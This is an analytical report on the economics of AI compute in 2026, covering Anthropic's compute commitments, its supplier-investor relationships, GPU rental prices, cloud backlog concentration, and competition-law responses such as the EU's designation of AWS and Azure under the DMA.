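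Payments due soon are a better measure of this risk than the long-term total. Anthropic's November filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would take in $68 billion over those 12 months, slightly less than the payments due. Its revenue would have to keep growing to cover these payments and its other costs, though it could also draw on the roughly $131 billion it has on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

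Ordering too little compute is expensive too. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, partly because it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It would have broken even if that capacity had cost about 11% less.

### When suppliers are also investors

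Some of the money Anthropic pays its suppliers still comes from those same suppliers, the circular spending that the FTC staff described. Under agreements from the spring of 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more, while Amazon bought $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion more. If Anthropic took all of it, the two companies would have supplied $50 billion, about a fifth of the $231 billion it must pay them. The rest would have to come from customers and other investors.

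The conditions on this money affect what Anthropic does. Amazon releases its additional money in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity under their commercial agreements. Google's further funding depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, and Google can delay it if Anthropic misses a target. A fall in sales could therefore cost Anthropic some of its funding when it needed money for its minimum payments.

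Amazon and Google have more influence over Anthropic as suppliers and lenders than as shareholders, and neither gets control through its shares. Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own cap. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, while its founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

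Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPUs, leases equipment to Anthropic and finances the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years at 9% compounded annually, it would owe $1.54 billion.

Amazon also earns money when customers buy Claude through Bedrock, its service for selling access to AI models. Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue, then pays Amazon for the infrastructure and gives it a share of the revenue. That share can rise if sales pass certain levels, according to *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026). Amazon bears the risk of weak demand in this arrangement, because Anthropic hasn't promised to pay for a fixed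 amount of capacity. Amazon is well paid for that risk, as Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Bedrock's operating margin was about 55% in the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic has also kept a choice of chips, using Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. In April 2026 it added CoreWeave as a supplier. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a draft of the S-1 also listed up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, two other neoclouds. Nvidia's chips are available from many clouds, so work that runs on them is easier to move than work tuned for a TPU or Trainium.

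### Renting from SpaceX

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and shows that their contract changed quickly. In June, Anthropic was due to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, and either side could give 90 days' notice after three months. By October, the companies had expanded the deal, and Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The earliest either company can now give notice is January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

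Anthropic is firmly committed to paying much less than the full $120.5 billion. If both agreements ended as early as possible, one would stop in early April and the other at the end of May. Anthropic would then pay for four to six months at the full rate, roughly $12 billion to $19 billion, plus whatever it had paid before December.

SpaceX can give notice and take its chips back, either for its own lab or for a customer who pays more. Elon Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." The danger for Anthropic is that SpaceX could leave before other suppliers have replacement capacity ready. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $213.8 billion of other arrangements that are conditional or that a party can end, but expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Before the SpaceX contract more than doubled in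 size, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that leaving SpaceX in a hurry would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

### The price of scarcity

Google also rents from SpaceX, and the reported price shows how much a buyer will pay for chips that are available now. *The Warring States Period* gives it as $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. With about 730 hours in a month, that is

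$920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) ≈ $11.50 per chip-hour

For comparison, a comment under the essay suggests $12 billion a year for a gigawatt of capacity on a long contract, with about 400,000 chips per gigawatt:

$12 billion ÷ (400,000 × 8,760) ≈ $3.40 per chip-hour

On these figures, Google pays about 3.3 times the long-contract price. The $3.40 combines a general estimate of $12 billion with the number of chips at a site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI, so it doesn't come from a single disclosed contract. However, both prices are for the same generation of Nvidia chips, Blackwell.

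The result depends on how much power each chip needs. SemiAnalysis puts a rack of 72 chips at 152 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would power about 474,000 chips. The long-contract price would then be about $2.90, and Google would be paying four times as much. A fair estimate is therefore that Google pays three to four times the long-contract price.

The premium is smaller when measured against ordinary short-term rentals. If Google's chips are GB200s, at 2.53 H100e each, $11.50 per chip-hour comes to about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00. In May, Epoch AI reported that hourly prices had risen by about 30% during 2026, which would raise that range to $1.95–$3.90, still less than Google was paying.

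Anthropic paid less per chip in June. Its $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 chips comes to about $5.30 per chip-hour, though many of those chips were older and slower than the ones Google rented. *The Warring States Period* used an earlier count of 220,000 chips, which would put the price at about $7.80.

Part of the premium pays for flexibility. SpaceX could lose a customer after a few months, while a builder with a five-year contract can borrow against guaranteed payments. Google and Anthropic also got large groups of working chips without waiting for new data centres. If chips became plentiful, customers would have less reason to pay the premium, and SpaceX would probably have to lower its prices or accept longer contracts.

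### Google as rival, investor and supplier

As Anthropic's supplier and shareholder, Google gains when Anthropic succeeds, but it loses when Anthropic takes customers from Gemini. Lightsource's *Google sold Anthropic a million TPUs* points out that Google Cloud earns credit for a large sale to a well-known lab, while Google DeepMind has to compete with that lab.

SemiAnalysis argues that Google Cloud won its conflict with DeepMind over chips and left DeepMind short. Kan and colleagues estimated in August that more than 20% of TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic, on top of the TPUs it rents. They said Google had sold compute on long contracts with no prospect of getting it back for DeepMind, while Meta and SpaceX had kept the option to reclaim theirs. 台灣產經新聞網 reported that the Anthropic deal covered up to a million of Google's TPUv7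 chips and had no clawback clause. A million of those chips would equal about 2.3 million H100 equivalents, well above the 1.58 million DeepMind probably had at the end of 2025.

Google's rental from SpaceX supports the claim that Google was short of compute. It was paying a very high price for about 280,000 H100e, roughly an eighth of what it had agreed to supply to Anthropic. But Google might have wanted those chips for cloud customers rather than DeepMind.

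The rest of the evidence is weaker. TPU shipments came to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If a fifth went to Anthropic, 1.6 million was left, about as much as DeepMind's entire supply nine months earlier. Other customers and Google's own services took some of that remainder. But DeepMind credited Gemini 4's strong results partly to more compute, so Google could still direct chips to its lab. DeepMind had also lost many senior researchers, which could explain much of its poor summer. The chip deal probably made DeepMind's problems worse, but there is little evidence that it was the main cause.

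The deal also made financial sense for Google. Kan and colleagues expected Google Cloud's revenue from TPU sales and AI business with outside companies to approach $200 billion a year by the end of 2027, compared with $12 billion for Gemini in mid-2026. Selling to Anthropic protects Google if DeepMind falls behind, because Google would still earn money from the leading lab's growth.

### Who depends on whom

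OpenAI and Microsoft still depend heavily on each other. Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Most of the $10 billion was probably payment for cloud services, since a 20% share of OpenAI's revenue would be only about $2 billion a quarter. Losing OpenAI would hurt Microsoft's AI business far more than the company as a whole. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden 2026) put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70% in August.

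Anthropic depends on Google and Amazon for most of its long-term capacity and can't easily leave either. Both companies have large businesses that don't involve Anthropic. Amazon needs Anthropic more for growth than for current income. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Bedrock, where at least 80% to 90% of customers use Anthropic's models, provided 4% of Amazon's cloud revenue in early 2026 but 30% of the increase in its gross profit over the year.

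SpaceX is more exposed. One unnamed customer provided about $5 billion, or 34.5%, of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. SpaceX had told US regulators in June that it wasn't substantially dependent on the Anthropic agreements, because it could easily rent the chips to someone else or use them itself. That claim is believable while compute is scarce, but much less so if Anthropic leaves because demand for AI has fallen.

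Oracle's position is the riskiest. The roughly $300 billion that AIStockWire counts for Oracle all comes from OpenAI, reportedly over about five years. That would average $60 billion a year, one and a half times OpenAI's revenue in September 2026. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would have to find other customers for the data centres it had built for OpenAI.

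## Working out what three dominant labs would do to cloud supply and prices

Oracle and the other suppliers are building for OpenAI and Anthropic, which still use a fairly small share of the world's compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the two labs had probably used 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If their share keeps rising, cloud companies will depend on fewer customers, and other customers will have to compete for the remaining chips.

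### How long the labs' share can keep growing

Epoch AI's illustration starts at 20%. The two labs quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI had been doing, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The table applies this formula starting at the end of 2025 and shows how much of each year's new compute the two labs would have to take.

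| End of year | Labs' share of all compute | Labs' share of compute added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | |
| 2026 | 27% | 30% |
| 2027 | 36% | 40% |
| 2028 | 47% | 53% |
| 2029 | 63% | 71% |
| 2030 | 84% | 95% |

The first two years match Dylan Patel's forecast for the two labs, although his was in gigawatts. In 2031 the labs would need 126% of the new compute, so before then either chip production has to speed up or the labs have to slow down.

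Speeding up production enough would be very expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. Epoch AI calculates that once the labs were using nearly all AI compute, this spending would have to more than double every year to keep their compute quadrupling, even with better chips. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

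Slower growth at the labs is more likely, and OpenAI's plans already suggest it. OpenAI expects its power capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold a year before that. Models could keep improving despite slower growth, since labs could still replace old chips and find better algorithms.

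Including a third lab brings the limit closer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 28% of running compute at the end of 2025. At the same growth rates, they would have half by the end of 2027, two-thirds by the end of 2028, and all of it in the spring of 2030.

Other users' compute could keep growing for most of that time. In the two-lab illustration, it grows almost 18-fold between 2025 and 2028, but growth later slows to only 28% in 2030. So newcomers could have plenty of compute over the next two or three years, provided they can afford it, even as the leading labs' share rises.

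### Bargaining between a few buyers and a few sellers

What anyone pays for compute depends on the alternatives. The mathematician John Nash published the standard model of two-sided bargaining in 1950. Let c be the lowest price that a cloud company would accept for an hour's use of a chip, which is what its next-best customer would pay. Let r be the highest price that a lab would pay, which is the cost of its next-best supply. If the two sides bargain equally well, they split the difference:

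price = (c + r) ÷ 2

The dollar amounts below are invented to show how the price moves.

| Situation | Next-best customer pays (c) | Next-best supply costs (r) | Agreed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand in balance | $2.50 | $3.50 | $3.00 |
| Chips are scarce | $4.50 | $7.50 | $6.00 |
| Chips are plentiful | $0.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| In balance, but few other labs could use the capacity | $1.50 | $3.50 | $2.50 |
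| In balance, and the lab can build its own data centre | $2.50 | $2.70 | $2.60 |
| In balance, but the lab has tuned its software for this cloud's chips | $2.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |

Having only three large labs mainly lowers c. A cloud company negotiating with one lab over a gigawatt of capacity would have just two other customers big enough to rent all of it, so the lab could demand a discount. That advantage nearly disappears in a shortage, when the other two labs want the capacity badly and thousands of smaller customers would rent parts of it. Prices could therefore be lower with three labs than with ten when chips are plentiful, but about the same when chips are scarce.

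A cloud company can walk away from a bad offer before it starts building. Once it has built a data centre for one lab, it can't get the money back, and the lab could threaten to leave unless the company lowers its price. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Minimum payments are the usual protection, because they fix the price before construction starts.

A lab with its own data centre has an alternative to renting from a cloud company, which is one reason for Anthropic to lease sites directly. But in a shortage the lab must compete with cloud companies for the same chips, so it saves at most the cloud company's profit margin. Designing a chip, as OpenAI agreed to do with Broadcom in October 2025, makes a lab less dependent on Nvidia, though the lab still needs a manufacturer and scarce memory.

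Cloud companies gain from their own chips in a different way. A customer of Amazon's Bedrock buys a model's output and doesn't deal with the hardware, so Amazon can run Claude on whichever chip is cheapest. An Amazon executive quoted by Ontiveros and colleagues said that Amazon's own Trainium chips were handling more than half of Bedrock's tokens by November 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have millions of business customers that a lab would like to reach. They were selling more than $10 billion of model access a year by May 2026, while Oracle and the neoclouds sold almost none.

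The profit figures from early 2026 fit this account. The operating margin of Amazon's cloud division rose about two percentage points in the first quarter, while Oracle and CoreWeave disappointed investors and Azure's margin was slowly falling. Google Cloud's margin also rose, but Ontiveros and colleagues consider this misleading because Alphabet records much of DeepMind's cost elsewhere. Renting Nvidia chips to a large lab looks like a much weaker business than selling the lab's models.

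The compute shortage has moved money from labs to their suppliers. OpenAI's revenue minus inference costs fell from 40% of revenue in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%. MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers* relays OpenAI's explanation that unexpected demand forced it to buy expensive compute at the last minute. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 58% in the third. Part of that increase paid for more compute rather than higher prices, so it overstates how much suppliers gained from the shortage.

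Cloud companies can't raise prices indefinitely, because the money has to come from the labs' customers. MBI Deep Dives points out that a rich competitor such as Alphabet could hold down the price of AI models for years, leaving OpenAI and Anthropic with less to spend. It considers the hyperscalers' long-term profits more vulnerable than investors realise.

### What happened to rents in 2026

Epoch AI named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause of the 30% rise in hourly chip prices it noted in May. Prices have kept rising since. The table combines contract prices from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* with spot prices, which are for immediate use without a long commitment, from Tunguz (2026), *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*. It also includes later price changes from TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, which used figures from the data company Silicon Data. The B200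 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Chip and type of rental | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 (+38%) | SemiAnalysis |
| B200, spot | Early March to mid-April 2026 | $2.31 to $4.95 (+114%) | Tunguz |
| B200, spot | May to November 2026 | +28% | TMTPost |
| B200, 12-month contract | May to November 2026 | +22% | TMTPost |
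| B200, 24-month contract | May to November 2026 | +14% | TMTPost |

The spring jump in B200 prices exaggerates the trend, because part of it was a recovery from an oddly low price. In early March a B200 cost slightly less on the spot market than an H100 on a one-year contract, although the B200 is more than twice as fast. The older H200 rose about 55% in the same six weeks, from $2.03 to $3.15.

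Many buyers probably expect chips to be easier to find by 2028. Prices for 24-month contracts rose only half as much as spot rental prices. If buyers thought the shortage would last for years, they should have bid up both by about the same amount.

Price levels are less reliable than price changes. In mid-October an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For the B200, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price of $9.52 at the end of November, but raising Tunguz's April price by Silicon Data's 28% gives only about $6.30. An analyst should follow one index over time rather than combine several.

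The indices all show that old chips have kept their value surprisingly well. Computer hardware usually gets cheaper to rent as faster models replace it, yet customers paid more to rent the H100 in its fourth year than in its third. Nvidia told investors on a November call that some multi-year rentals of Hopper chips were renewing at twice the original price, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026). DoNews generated its account of the call automatically, so the figure needs checking against Nvidia's transcript.

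### Access for smaller firms and universities

In early 2026, small buyers struggled to find chips at any price. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, the kind of chip Nvidia makes. Customers who had capacity kept it, even after prices rose. Large cloud companies also had to wait. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving later than planned, as Sean noted.

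Small customers also pay more. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) lists the September price of a server with eight H100s, rented on demand, as $55.04 an hour at Amazon and $88.49 at Google. That is $6.88 and $11.06 per chip, or 2.5 and 4 times the neocloud transaction price a month later. Few large customers pay list prices, so these prices mostly affect buyers who rent too little to negotiate.

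A university research group with $1 million to spend on H100s for a year could have rented 67 at the contract price of October 2025. It could rent 42 at the transaction price of October 2026, 17 at Amazon's list price, and 10 at Google's. A university that depends on grants also can't easily promise years of minimum payments, which is how the labs get priority.

Firms that only want to use AI models have had a much easier year. According to DoNews' summary, Nvidia's finance chief said the cost of a token had fallen by nearly 60% since May, as chips and software became more efficient. A start-up that builds on someone else's model benefits from that decline even while rents rise. The shortage most hurts those who train their own models or study how training works, including newcomers that might otherwise become a fourth or fifth lab.

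The three labs are only partly responsible for the shortage. Demand for open-weight models has also grown, Meta has been renting compute on top of what it owns, and the boom has raised prices for memory, fibre-optic cable and gas turbines. Rents would probably be just as high if ten labs together wanted as much compute as today's leaders do. But three labs can reserve capacity years ahead more easily than ten can, which leaves less for customers who need to rent by the month.

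### How much of the backlog comes from two customers

Cloud companies report those reservations as backlog, the revenue they expect from signed contracts. They also report remaining performance obligations, an accounting measure that usually comes to nearly the same amount. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) lists CoreWeave's two totals on 30 September 2026 as $132.5 billion and $132.3 billion.

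Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion on that date, 73% more than a year earlier, according to its *FY27 Q1* earnings release. That implies growth of about $286 billion. In those 12 months OpenAI committed $250 billion to Azure and Anthropic committed at least $44.9 billion, so the two customers' contracts could account for all of the growth.

The table compares the labs' contracts with each supplier's backlog. OpenAI's contract totals come from AIStockWire, and Amazon's backlog comes from Sean. Oracle's backlog is from November 2025, so its percentage is less current than the others.

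| Supplier | Backlog ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) | Both labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 677 | 250 | 44.9 | 44% |
| Amazon | 578 | 138 | 110.0 | 43% |
| Oracle | 523 | 300 | none counted | 57% |

These percentages are probably a little high, because the backlog no longer includes the part of their orders that the labs have already used. Microsoft's January 2026 disclosure, which attributed about 45% of a $625 billion backlog to OpenAI, supports a figure of this size.

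For Google, the known minimum is Anthropic's $121.3 billion. Neither Google nor OpenAI has disclosed how much OpenAI spends on Google's cloud.

A large backlog can take years to turn into revenue. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments, spread evenly over the contracts, are worth about $16.5 billion a year to Google, $11 billion to Amazon and $6.7 billion to Microsoft. The cloud companies also have to build the capacity before they can charge for it.

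Current revenue is a better guide to what a cloud company would immediately lose if a lab defaulted. OpenAI provided 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That debt equals more than two months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI. Microsoft's operating profit was $45.9 billion in the same quarter, so it could survive a default that would ruin a smaller supplier.

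Neoclouds are more exposed. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's largest customer provided 30% of its revenue in that quarter, and that the largest customer of Nebius, another neocloud, provided 33%. Their filings identify customers only by letter, and some may be hyperscalers that rent chips and pass them on to a lab. The neocloud would then depend on a lab with which it has no contract. At the extreme, the neocloud Nscale holds commitments worth 3,133 times its annual revenue, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

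Share price movements on 8 October 2026 gave a small indication of this exposure. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had been working with about $70 billion. The difference was largely due to accounting. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI doesn't, so investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure to match. Shares in the companies that depend most on OpenAI's ability to pay still fell during the day, CoreWeave's by 8%, Oracle's by 6% and Nvidia's by 3%.

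The general cloud market depends less on the labs than these backlogs suggest. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Google and Microsoft have probably gained share since then, as Azure's revenue grew by 48% in the year to September 2026 and Google Cloud's was growing by more than 60% a year in early 2026. Most of this revenue does not come from AI. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that AI made up 36% of Google Cloud's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 27% of Azure's and 10% of Amazon's cloud revenue.

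### If the boom ends

A collapse in demand would hurt the cloud companies because labs have promised to pay them more than the labs' customers have promised to spend. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. In June, its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, about 26 times as much.

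If customers cut back, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips left idle. Running extra queries on them would cost it almost nothing, so it would have good reason to cut prices, and its rivals would have to follow. Cloud companies would keep collecting minimum payments until a lab ran out of money, and could then lose a large part of their backlog at once.

Lenders have already become more cautious. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, though September may have been an unusually weak month. Rents for B200s kept rising through the autumn, so this looks so far like a shortage of money to build data centres, with demand for compute still strong. If the shortage continues, fewer new chips will come into use, which will strengthen companies that already own chips or have firm contracts and hurt newcomers,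 even without a crash.

Wheeler uses the American railways as a precedent for dominant companies absorbing their rivals in a bust. Railway construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026). After the panic of 1893, bankers such as J.P. Morgan combined many bankrupt lines into a few large systems. The nearest equivalent in AI would be Amazon, Google or Microsoft buying failed neoclouds and hiring the staff of failed labs.

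Historical estimates of railway investment differ too much to show whether the AI boom is larger than the railway boom. Fortune puts railway investment at nearly 5% of GDP at its height in the early 1870s, while Parekh shows a peak of 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for AI. Wheeler's argument depends less on the size of the boom than on who still has cash when it ends. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, similarly argues that the cloud companies can bear losses for years and still profit from demand for computing.

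The opposing view is that a bust would open the market, because idle chips would become cheap. If OpenAI and Anthropic had halved their use at the end of 2025, they would have freed the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, more than Anthropic's entire supply. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an H100 and its share of other equipment costs about 12 cents an hour, so an owner with no better customer would accept a very low rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $190 million at October's transaction price and $70 million at $1 an hour.

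Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* gives reasons to doubt that the benefits would spread as they did after earlier busts. Railway owners couldn't collect much of what their customers gained from cheap transport, but hyperscalers can keep more of the gains because they sell models and applications as well as computing power. Google, for example, could give its idle chips to DeepMind instead of renting them to a competitor.

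Chips also age much faster than railway track. Amazon writes off its servers over five years, so a newcomer would have to raise money and hire researchers quickly, probably while investors were still recovering from their losses. Meta, or a company that already hosts open-weight models, would be better placed than a start-up to take advantage of low rents. The models could stay useful for longer than the chips. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could play the part that abandoned infrastructure played after earlier busts, since people could go on using and improving them even if the labs that trained them had closed.

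## Deciding what competition authorities should do

High rents and scarce chips can hurt smaller firms without anyone breaking competition law. Before intervening, an authority normally defines the market, shows that a company has power in it, identifies how that power harms buyers or rivals, and chooses a remedy for that harm. Skipping a step can lead to a remedy for the wrong problem. For example, forcing labs to cut their prices wouldn't help a university that can't rent chips.

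### Why three firms are not unlawful in themselves

American law sets no minimum number of sellers in a market. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade and bars a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. A company that wins most of a market with a better product hasn't broken the law, and it can charge whatever buyers will pay. European Union law likewise allows a company to be dominant but forbids it to abuse that position.

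Three labs could legally keep prices high if each expected the others to do the same. An agreement would be illegal, which is why the subscribers suing four AI companies over their support for a slowdown allege that the companies made one. The number of sellers matters more when two of them want to merge, because authorities can block a deal that would make the market too concentrated.

Some newer laws, including the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) and Britain's digital markets regime, impose duties on a company because of its market position, without proof that it has broken the law.

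In an ordinary case, an authority still has to show market power. Goldstein and Salib distinguish direct evidence, such as prices that rise after a merger, from indirect evidence, such as barriers to new competitors. They think the direct evidence points to strong competition. For example, OpenAI launched o3 at $10 per million input tokens and the more capable GPT-5 at $1.25.

Prices per token can mislead. The OECD warns that AI agents use so many more tokens per task that the cost of using AI could rise even as tokens get cheaper. An authority should therefore track the price of a finished task. It also has to distinguish market power from scarcity, since labs in a competitive market would also raise prices if chips became more expensive. Stronger evidence of market power would be a lab raising its prices without losing customers when its costs had not risen.

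### Foreclosure as the main theory of harm

A cloud company with its own lab could foreclose a competing lab by withholding chips, or a lab could foreclose a competing application by withholding its model. In either case, an authority asks whether the supplier can shut rivals out, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether buyers would be worse off.

Simple arithmetic helps with the question of profit. Let L be the profit a lab gives up when it stops selling model access to a rival application. Let G be the profit it would earn if all of that application's users moved to its own product, and d the share who actually would. Cutting off the rival pays if

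d × G > L

Suppose L is $40 million a year and G is $160 million. The lab gains only if more than a quarter of the users move. If the application can switch to another lab's model and loses 5% of its users, the lab earns $8 million and gives up $40 million. Foreclosure therefore makes more sense for a lab when its customers have few good alternatives, and having only three labs limits those alternatives.

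The best-known case involves Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool used Claude. Anthropic cut off its access in 2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Brookings points to another possible motive: Anthropic was promoting its own coding agent, Claude Code, to the same customers.

Later events fit Anthropic's explanation better. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Cognition, another maker of coding agents, bought Windsurf in July 2025. Windsurf then regained access to Claude even though it still competed with Claude Code.

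Windsurf would probably have struggled to win an American antitrust case. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist can usually refuse to deal with a rival. A narrow exception, from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), covers a monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival for no good business reason. Anthropic had been selling to Windsurf willingly, but its share of business spending on language models was too low for a monopoly (32% in mid-2025, according to Menlo Ventures), and Windsurf could turn to OpenAI's or Google's models. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's share of coding alone was 54%, so a similar case today would be closer.

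Cursor would be a bigger test. Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot have roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together hold over 70% of it, according to figures that Brookings cites. Cursor lets its users choose among several labs' models. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reported in May that SpaceX would probably buy Cursor. Cursor would then have a reason to favour SpaceX's Grok models, and any other lab supplying Cursor would face the choice that Anthropic faced with Windsurf. If the leading labs all refused to supply Cursor, its users would lose the best models, and US law would still offer little help unless the labs had agreed with each other to refuse.

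The labs' terms already allow such refusals. Google and OpenAI forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms go further and also forbid building "a competing product or service". As Anthropic moves into legal and financial tools, that wording could apply to more of its customers. Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch, and blocked xAI in January 2026. Those refusals worry competition authorities less, because both companies have their own models.

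Open-weight models limit the damage from a lab's refusal to supply its model, because an application developer that loses access to Claude can run GLM or Kimi instead. Rules against Chinese models would weaken this protection, so a government that adopts such rules for security reasons should expect the American labs' bargaining power to grow.

Foreclosure by cloud companies would mostly threaten newcomers. Google has a motive to favour DeepMind over Anthropic, but its shares in Anthropic and their large supply contract give it reasons to keep providing Anthropic with chips. A new lab asking Google for a large block of chips would have neither Google's investment nor an existing contract to protect it.

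### Where official action stands

Authorities have gone further with cloud companies than with labs. In the United States, the FTC has studied the labs' partnerships, and Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that it was also opening a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, covering its cloud, software licensing and AI businesses.

The EU took the biggest step on 8 December 2026, when it named Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure as the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives three reasons: AWS and Azure are the two largest cloud services in the EU, they have led the market for nearly two decades, and their proprietary technology makes it hard for businesses to leave. The companies have six months to comply.

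The DMA normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Cloud companies sell mainly to other companies, which makes individual users hard to count, so the European Commission had to investigate AWS and Azure separately. In June it reached the preliminary view that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor" in how customers choose a cloud (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). A cloud company's deal with a leading lab can therefore strengthen its hold on customers who buy mostly ordinary computing.

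It is less clear how much the designation will change. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, explains that two of the DMA's duties apply fairly directly to cloud computing. Gatekeepers must let users switch between software services on their platforms, and they must make data portable continuously and in real time. The EU can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. But few of the other duties suit cloud computing, and the Commission is still investigating whether the DMA can deal with the sector's problems.

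Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon plans to appeal and that Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud. Although Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, the omission is important for AI because Google is the only one of the three big cloud companies with its own frontier lab, and so has the clearest motive to favour one. Ramzanali and Wheeler also report that the Commission decided against extending the DMA to generative AI services. The new duties therefore apply to two of the labs' main suppliers but not to the labs.

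Britain has been more cautious. In July 2025, the *Cloud services market investigation* by its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. According to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*, the CMA thought AI's effect on cloud competition had been limited so far but expected it to grow.

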